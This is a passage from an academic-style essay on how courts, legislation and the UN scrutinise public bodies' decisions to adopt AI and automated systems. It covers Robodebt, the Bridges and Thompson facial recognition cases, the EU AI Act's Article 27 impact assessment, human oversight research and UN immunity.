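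Langford regards public administration as a kind of technology, made up of rules, institutions, places and people. Parts of it have long been automatic. Norway was already calculating housing benefits without human decisions in 1972. Courts and welfare offices were also tools of control, exclusion and surveillance long before computers, so critics who look only at the new software risk comparing it with a humane state that never existed. Officials' decisions are a "black box" too, reflecting prejudice, habit, laziness and error. Langford wants the debate to aim at minimising danger, whether a machine or a human causes it.

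This requires better evidence than critics usually offer. Alston's report listed 1,132 eligibility errors in Ontario's welfare software, affecting US$101 million in payments. The errors were clear in 2015, but Langford had difficulty finding the same problem in the auditor's later reports and asks whether the government had fixed it. If it had, Ontario is an example of a bad launch and weaker evidence about automated welfare in general. McGregor could still reply that scrutiny before a launch is meant to catch such errors.

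McGregor can accept much of the objection. Her approach starts from the organisation, so it already covers more than the software, as Langford recommends. It also allows an organisation to argue that its old methods were poor, because McGregor asks in the afterword whether a change advances the principles behind the organisation's mandate, and prejudiced or careless officials do not serve those principles.

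A harder objection to answer is that only those proposing a change have to justify themselves. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 80 of every 1,000 valid benefit claims, and a well-tested model would wrongly refuse 50. If the office spends a year consulting the public before it adopts the model, 30 more people in every 1,000 go without money they should have received. Under the afterword's approach, nobody has to justify this, because the office has not changed anything.

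The best solution is probably to ask for reasons in both cases, so that an office would also have to explain keeping its old method when a credible alternative makes fewer mistakes. Murray's test partly does this, because the police must record how well their existing methods work to compare them with facial recognition. Error rates alone would not settle the matter. The 50 people the model refuses may include some whom an official would have paid after hearing them, and it matters whether they can appeal.

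Langford also thinks that the usual human rights demands, such as a clear legal basis and services for people who are not online, will not be enough without new digital tools for those affected. After Australia's Robodebt scheme sent out half a million flawed debt notices, advocacy groups set up a website that automated complaints and helped people to organise. McGregor does not consider this form of friction. It comes late, after adoption, but does not depend on the agency's willingness to listen. It does need money, which Langford observes that investors in legal technology rarely direct towards the public interest.

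### When nobody in particular chose

McGregor's approach needs an organisation that made a choice and can explain it. Such an organisation is difficult to find when a system runs on a mixture of public and private infrastructure, as modern systems often do. *Anti-Solutionism and Anti-Formalism in Global Algorithmic Governance Studies* (Mignot-Mahdavi, 2024) discusses this problem in a review of Claudia Aradau and Tobias Blanke's 2022 book *Algorithmic Reason*. The review appeared in the same journal as McGregor's afterword and cites Benvenisti's Foreword among works on private platforms.

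One of the book's cases concerns refugees for whom digital payments fail, either because international sanctions restrict financial transactions in the host country or because the refugees lack documents to prove their identity. It is not obvious whose choice left them without money. An aid agency may have decided to pay digitally, a payment company may have written the identity checks, and governments imposed the sanctions. Each could give a sensible reason for its part.

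Mignot-Mahdavi's deeper objection in the review is to "solutionism", the belief that technology is an object for human experts to shape and fix. Mignot-Mahdavi finds this belief widespread among international lawyers. Aradau and Blanke's studies challenge this confidence in human agency by showing that people and algorithms influence each other within networks that nobody controls from outside. McGregor would agree with part of this, but she still assumes in the afterword that an organisation can stop, consider the alternatives and choose. An aid agency whose donors, suppliers and partners all use the same database may feel that it has no alternative.

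Public law has a partial answer. Its doctrines normally attribute responsibility for using a statutory power to a human being who bears political and social responsibility, and they assume that this person can give clear reasons (Bateman 2019, *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*). Bateman therefore advises lawyers to be sceptical of proposals to automate such powers until the systems meet these standards. On this view, a minister must answer for a decision even if a dozen people and companies contributed to it. An aid agency does not exercise powers under a national statute, but one could treat it similarly. It would have to explain why it chose digital payments and what it offers people without papers, even though it did not create the sanctions.

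McGregor never claimed that this would be sufficient. The afterword calls for a "wider accountability matrix" that also deals with the power of technology companies, and McGregor and colleagues want a framework that can handle several actors with different kinds of responsibility. But their framework is weakest for companies, which often know the most about the system.

Suppose a local council's child protection office has used the same case-management software for years. The supplier then installs an update that adds a risk score for each family and switches it on by default. Social workers begin to look at the score. The council never decided to adopt it, so there was no decision to consult on. The law can still hold the council accountable for what happens, but this is of limited use if the council doesn't know about the score until a newspaper reports it.

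The internal controls that Haim favours would be more useful here than a court. Yee-Fui Ng, writing about Robodebt and similar failures, proposes combining legal, political and managerial controls on automated government decisions. For the council, a managerial control could be as simple as a contract requiring the supplier to announce new functions and leave them switched off until the council decides whether it wants them.

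## Courts, legislation and the United Nations: scrutiny of decisions to deploy AI, 2020 to 2026

McGregor left open who should hear a public body's reasons for adopting AI, and what should happen if those reasons are poor. Courts, legislators and the United Nations have since had to deal with both questions. They did so for their own purposes, so their answers are a test of her argument but not evidence that it influenced them.

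### Facial recognition in court

South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. On one December day in Cardiff, officers compared passing shoppers' faces with watchlists of 919 people, including everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. The software found ten possible matches, eight of them correct, and the police made two arrests. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who says he walked past the cameras, challenged this deployment, a later one at a defence exhibition, and the force's continuing trial of the technology.

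In *R (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal accepted three of his five grounds.

| Ground | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The use of the cameras was not "in accordance with the law" | Succeeded | The rules did not make clear whom officers could put on a watchlist or where they could use the cameras |
| The interference with privacy was disproportionate | Failed | The effect on Bridges was negligible, and adding up other people's negligible effects did not make it weightier |
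| The data protection impact assessment was inadequate | Succeeded | It assumed that the police were respecting the right to privacy, so it missed the risks from officers' wide discretion |
| The lower court should have ruled on a data policy document | Failed | The regulator had not yet published guidance on such documents, and the force could revise its own |
| The police breached their equality duty | Succeeded | They never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex |

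The judges mostly reviewed the rules governing the technology, not the decision to use it. Bridges no longer disputed that the police had the power to deploy the cameras. Under the usual proportionality test, a court considers whether a less intrusive measure would have been enough, a question that is also central to Murray's test for deployment. But Bridges's lawyers made no submissions on it, so the court never had to decide whether ordinary policing could have found the same people. Both sides agreed that a declaration of unlawfulness was the only remedy needed, which left the force free to write better rules and continue using the cameras.

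The equality duty came closer to what McGregor wanted. Before adopting a policy, a public authority must consider how it may affect people of different races and sexes, and must seek any relevant information it lacks, often by consulting the groups concerned. South Wales Police could not find out what data the software was trained on, because the manufacturer treated this as a commercial secret. The Court of Appeal thought the secrecy might be understandable but held that it did not release the police from their duty. The court also rejected the argument that a trial called for less care, saying that it was, if anything, more important to gather the information before or during a trial.

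English law can require a public body to examine a technology before using it. However, the duty covers only equality, and a body that has rigorously considered equality may decide for itself how much weight to give it. A police force could satisfy the duty without explaining why it needed the cameras.

Six years later, the High Court heard a challenge to the London police's policy on the same technology. The system had matched one claimant, a community worker named Shaun Thompson, to a picture of his brother. The other, Silkie Carlo, directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch. They argued that the policy, adopted in September 2024, still left officers too free to decide where, why and against whom to use the cameras. In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the court dismissed the claim. The policy allows only three kinds of deployment (at crime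 or missing-person hotspots, for protective security, and on specific intelligence about a wanted person) and requires a proportionality assessment each time.

The police had therefore corrected the kind of faults that the court found in *Bridges*. This is an improvement, and the assessment before each deployment resembles Murray's test, but the police carry it out themselves. The High Court said it was not concerned with the merits of facial recognition as a policing tool. It refused to admit expert reports on the technology's geographical reach and effectiveness because they did not help to decide whether the policy was lawful. Murray would want this kind of evidence before deployment. It might have been admissible if the claimants had argued that the policy was disproportionate, but they did not. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial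 recognition* that an appeal was due to follow.

### What administrative law can review

Yee-Fui Ng's 2025 book *Combatting the Code* compares how Australia, Britain and the United States control automated decisions by government. In all three countries, a court reviewing an official decision looks mainly at its legality. Judges may ask whether the official had the power to make the decision, took the right matters into account and treated the person fairly, but they do not usually ask whether the agency was wise to buy the software.

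Automation can even make it hard to identify a decision to review. In *Pintarich*, a 2018 Australian case, the tax office sent a man a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive some interest if he paid a lump sum by a certain date. He paid, and the office later demanded the interest. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a legally binding decision because no official had gone through the mental process of making one; the third dissented. The majority's approach protects an agency from its machine's mistakes but leaves the person who relied on the letter worse off.

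Political controls can go further, as the later history of Robodebt shows. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to call witnesses, questioned the ministers and officials who had introduced the scheme. Its 2023 report found that the department had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging people's income in this way would need a change in the law, but that the proposal put to cabinet left this out. The ministers and officials had to explain in public why they had chosen to automate, but this happened years after the scheme began, and only because it had failed so badly. This supports Ng's case for combining legal, political and managerial controls, since a manager or a parliamentary committee could have demanded the legal advice in 2015.

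### Europe's impact assessment

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires organisations, before they first use a high-risk AI system, to assess how it may affect fundamental rights. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 27*, the duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain other users, such as banks that assess people's creditworthiness. Systems for running critical infrastructure are exempt.

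The assessment has six parts. The organisation must describe the process in which it will use the system, for how long and how often, and which groups of people this may affect. It must then identify the specific risks to those people, explain how humans will oversee the system, and say what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

None of these six parts covers the reason for using AI. A benefits office could complete them all without saying what was wrong with its old method or whether hiring more staff would have worked better. The office might drop the plan because of the risks, but the Act does not require it to compare the plan with an alternative. The office also does not have to consult anyone, although the Act's preamble suggests involving affected groups and independent experts.

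Data protection law partly fills the gap. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an impact assessment must cover whether the processing of personal data is necessary and proportionate to its purpose. The separate directive for the police does not list this among the required contents of an assessment. A welfare office may therefore have to give a fuller written justification than a police force, though the police have greater power to harm people.

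In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, made it easier to combine the rights assessment with the data protection assessment. Under the original wording, which activeMind.legal reproduces, the rights assessment had to "complement" any data protection assessment. The new wording, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the organisation copy in the relevant parts of the data protection assessment or refer to them. The EU's AI Office must also provide a questionnaire to simplify the task. These changes avoid some duplication but could encourage the box-ticking that the judges in *Bridges* warned against.

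Once the assessment is complete, the organisation normally notifies the national market surveillance authority, which does not have to approve the plan. The consequences of skipping the assessment are uncertain because the Act sets maximum fines for breaches of several duties but not for breaches of Article 27, so penalties depend on national law. Each country also decides to what extent its own public authorities can be fined.

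The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the systems that Article 27 covers. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules. These reasons apply more to the engineering requirements than to Article 27, because a public body needs no technical standard to say whom its system will affect. But it does need information from the supplier, whose duties were also postponed.

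If a supplier put a system on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Union explains in the preamble that the relevant date is when the supplier sold the first unit of that model. A city that first buys a benefits-screening system in 2028 might therefore not have to assess it until 2030, if the model dates from 2027. McGregor would find this the wrong way round, because the city is making a new decision to use an old product.

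### Does human oversight work?

Article 27 lets an organisation count human oversight among its safeguards without showing that the oversight works. In 2022 the American scholar Ben Green examined this kind of assurance in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green collected 41 policies and found three approaches: restricting decisions made by a machine alone, stressing that officials could depart from the algorithm, and requiring "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared the policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require.

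Green also argued that such policies can make matters worse. An agency can defend a faulty tool by pointing to the human who checks it, and that human may then take the blame when it fails. He proposed requiring agencies to first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Green's proposal is close to McGregor's position but more definite about the evidence and about who decides.

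In 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one that did not. This suggests that adding a human reviewer is not enough to remove bias, although an experiment cannot reproduce the conditions of a real office, where mistakes have consequences and people can ask colleagues for help.

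Thompson's case shows how the human check can fail on the street. After the false match in February 2024, officers stopped him, asked him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. A human check is likely to be weak here, because brothers may look alike to people as well as to software. One incident is little evidence of how often this happens, but the Court of Appeal had already observed in 2020 that people are known to misidentify faces, and it refused to treat the police operator's check as an answer to the question of bias.

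### The United Nations writes its own rules

The global bodies that McGregor and Benvenisti had in mind are mostly beyond the reach of these courts and laws. They also have many uses for AI. The Internet Governance Forum's *Technology and human rights due diligence at the UN* (2023) mentions risk prediction, humanitarian and development aid, and peace operations. The UN Secretary-General had asked the UN human rights office, OHCHR, to write UN-wide guidance on assessing how new technologies affect human rights.

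By June 2023, OHCHR was on its fourth draft of the *UN Secretary-General's Guidance on Human Rights Due Diligence for Digital Technology Use* (2023), which included a checklist and a section on why UN bodies should carry out due diligence. The final version followed in 2024. Human rights due diligence began as a standard for companies, which the UN had been asking them to meet since 2011, and the guidance applied it to the UN itself. UNHCR's *Human rights due diligence* still defines it as a process by which enterprises identify, prevent, mitigate and account for harm to human rights.

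The final guidance, OHCHR's *Human Rights Due Diligence for Digital Technology Use*, covers a technology from conception and design through acquisition and use to disposal. An agency that follows it should begin due diligence before signing a contract, the stage at which McGregor wanted the points of friction. This is earlier than Article 27, which requires an assessment only before first use, when the organisation may already have paid for the system.

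Due diligence, however, is mainly a way of finding and reducing harm. It can give an agency a reason to abandon a project, but an agency can do it well without asking whether it needed the technology. In 2022 the heads of the UN organisations endorsed a separate document that addresses need more directly, a set of ten principles for the ethical use of AI. Under one of them, any use of AI should be justified, and should go no further than is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim within the organisation's mandate. This wording is close to McGregor's argument, but neither document gives a refugee or an aid recipient an independent body that can decide whether an agency has complied.

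The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, committed itself to a digital transformation strategy before it had settled how to examine the strategy's effects on people's rights. The strategy ran from 2022 to 2026 and was meant to make UNHCR's help to refugees more efficient and effective. According to Digital Watch's *Technology and Human Rights Due Diligence at the UN* (2023), UNHCR was still developing a formal policy on human rights due diligence in 2023. It did already have rules on privacy, data protection and procurement.

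International organisations also influence governments' choices. Jordan runs a cash-transfer programme, with World Bank funding, that uses an algorithm to rank families by poverty. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that the algorithm used 57 indicators and missed people in need, partly because its measures of wealth did not reflect how they lived. Human Rights Watch recommended moving towards support for everyone instead of ranking people more precisely. The dispute is about whether to target aid by algorithm, so a more accurate model would not settle it. The Bank could answer that a fixed budget goes further if it reaches the poorest families first. Jordan's government adopted the system and the Bank paid for part of it, so both should have to make that case.

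In 2025 the UN General Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. These bodies deal with AI worldwide, but they do not audit UN agencies or hear complaints from people harmed by an agency's system.

### Immunity from the courts

Someone who loses aid because of a national government's algorithm can try to sue, but the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protects the UN from every form of legal process unless it expressly waives its immunity. This immunity is meant to keep the UN independent, since a UN mission could hardly work if courts in each host country could give it orders. The convention also requires the UN to provide another way of settling disputes "of a private law character", such as claims over contracts or traffic accidents.

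The cholera epidemic in Haiti shows how little this can help people outside the organisation. UN peacekeepers brought the disease to the country in 2010, and thousands of people died. When victims claimed compensation, the UN refused to consider the claims, saying that this would involve reviewing political and policy matters. A US appeals court upheld its immunity in 2016. A decision to rank refugees by algorithm is arguably a policy matter too, so the UN could give the same answer to anyone who challenged it. Political pressure had some effect in Haiti, but the Secretary-General did not apologise for not having done enough until later in 2016, six years after the outbreak began.

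Other international organisations have less protection. In *Jam v International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that the World Bank's private lending arm had only the same immunity as a foreign government, which does not cover some commercial activities. The Indian villagers who had sued over a power plant still lost, because the lower courts found that their case was not based on such activity in the United States. The ruling does not affect the UN, whose immunity comes from its own treaty.

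Inside the UN, employees can take complaints to a staff tribunal, but refugees cannot. Auditors and the Joint Inspection Unit, which examines management across the UN system, can look into a technology project and make recommendations. Member states and donors can demand reasons and withhold money. The people affected can use an agency's complaints procedure if they know an algorithm was involved. A body like the World Bank's Inspection Panel would suit McGregor's purpose better. It could receive a complaint from a refugee camp, ask for the agency's due diligence records and publish its findings, though it could not order the agency to stop. The UN would not have to give up its immunity.

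### Budget cuts as a test

McGregor's warning about mandate trade-offs should be easiest to test when money is short. In 2025 the Secretary-General proposed cutting the UN's regular budget for 2026 by about 15% and the posts it funds by nearly a fifth. No well-documented case seems to exist yet of a UN body adopting AI because of these cuts and another part of its work suffering, so the warning remains plausible but unproven for the organisations it mainly concerned.

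Such a case would be hard to establish even if it existed. If a refugee agency closed ten of its 30 reception desks and introduced a chatbot in the same year, the chatbot might have given managers a reason to close the desks, or it might equally have kept some service going after donors forced the closures. To find out which, someone would need to see the agency's budget papers and the options its managers rejected.
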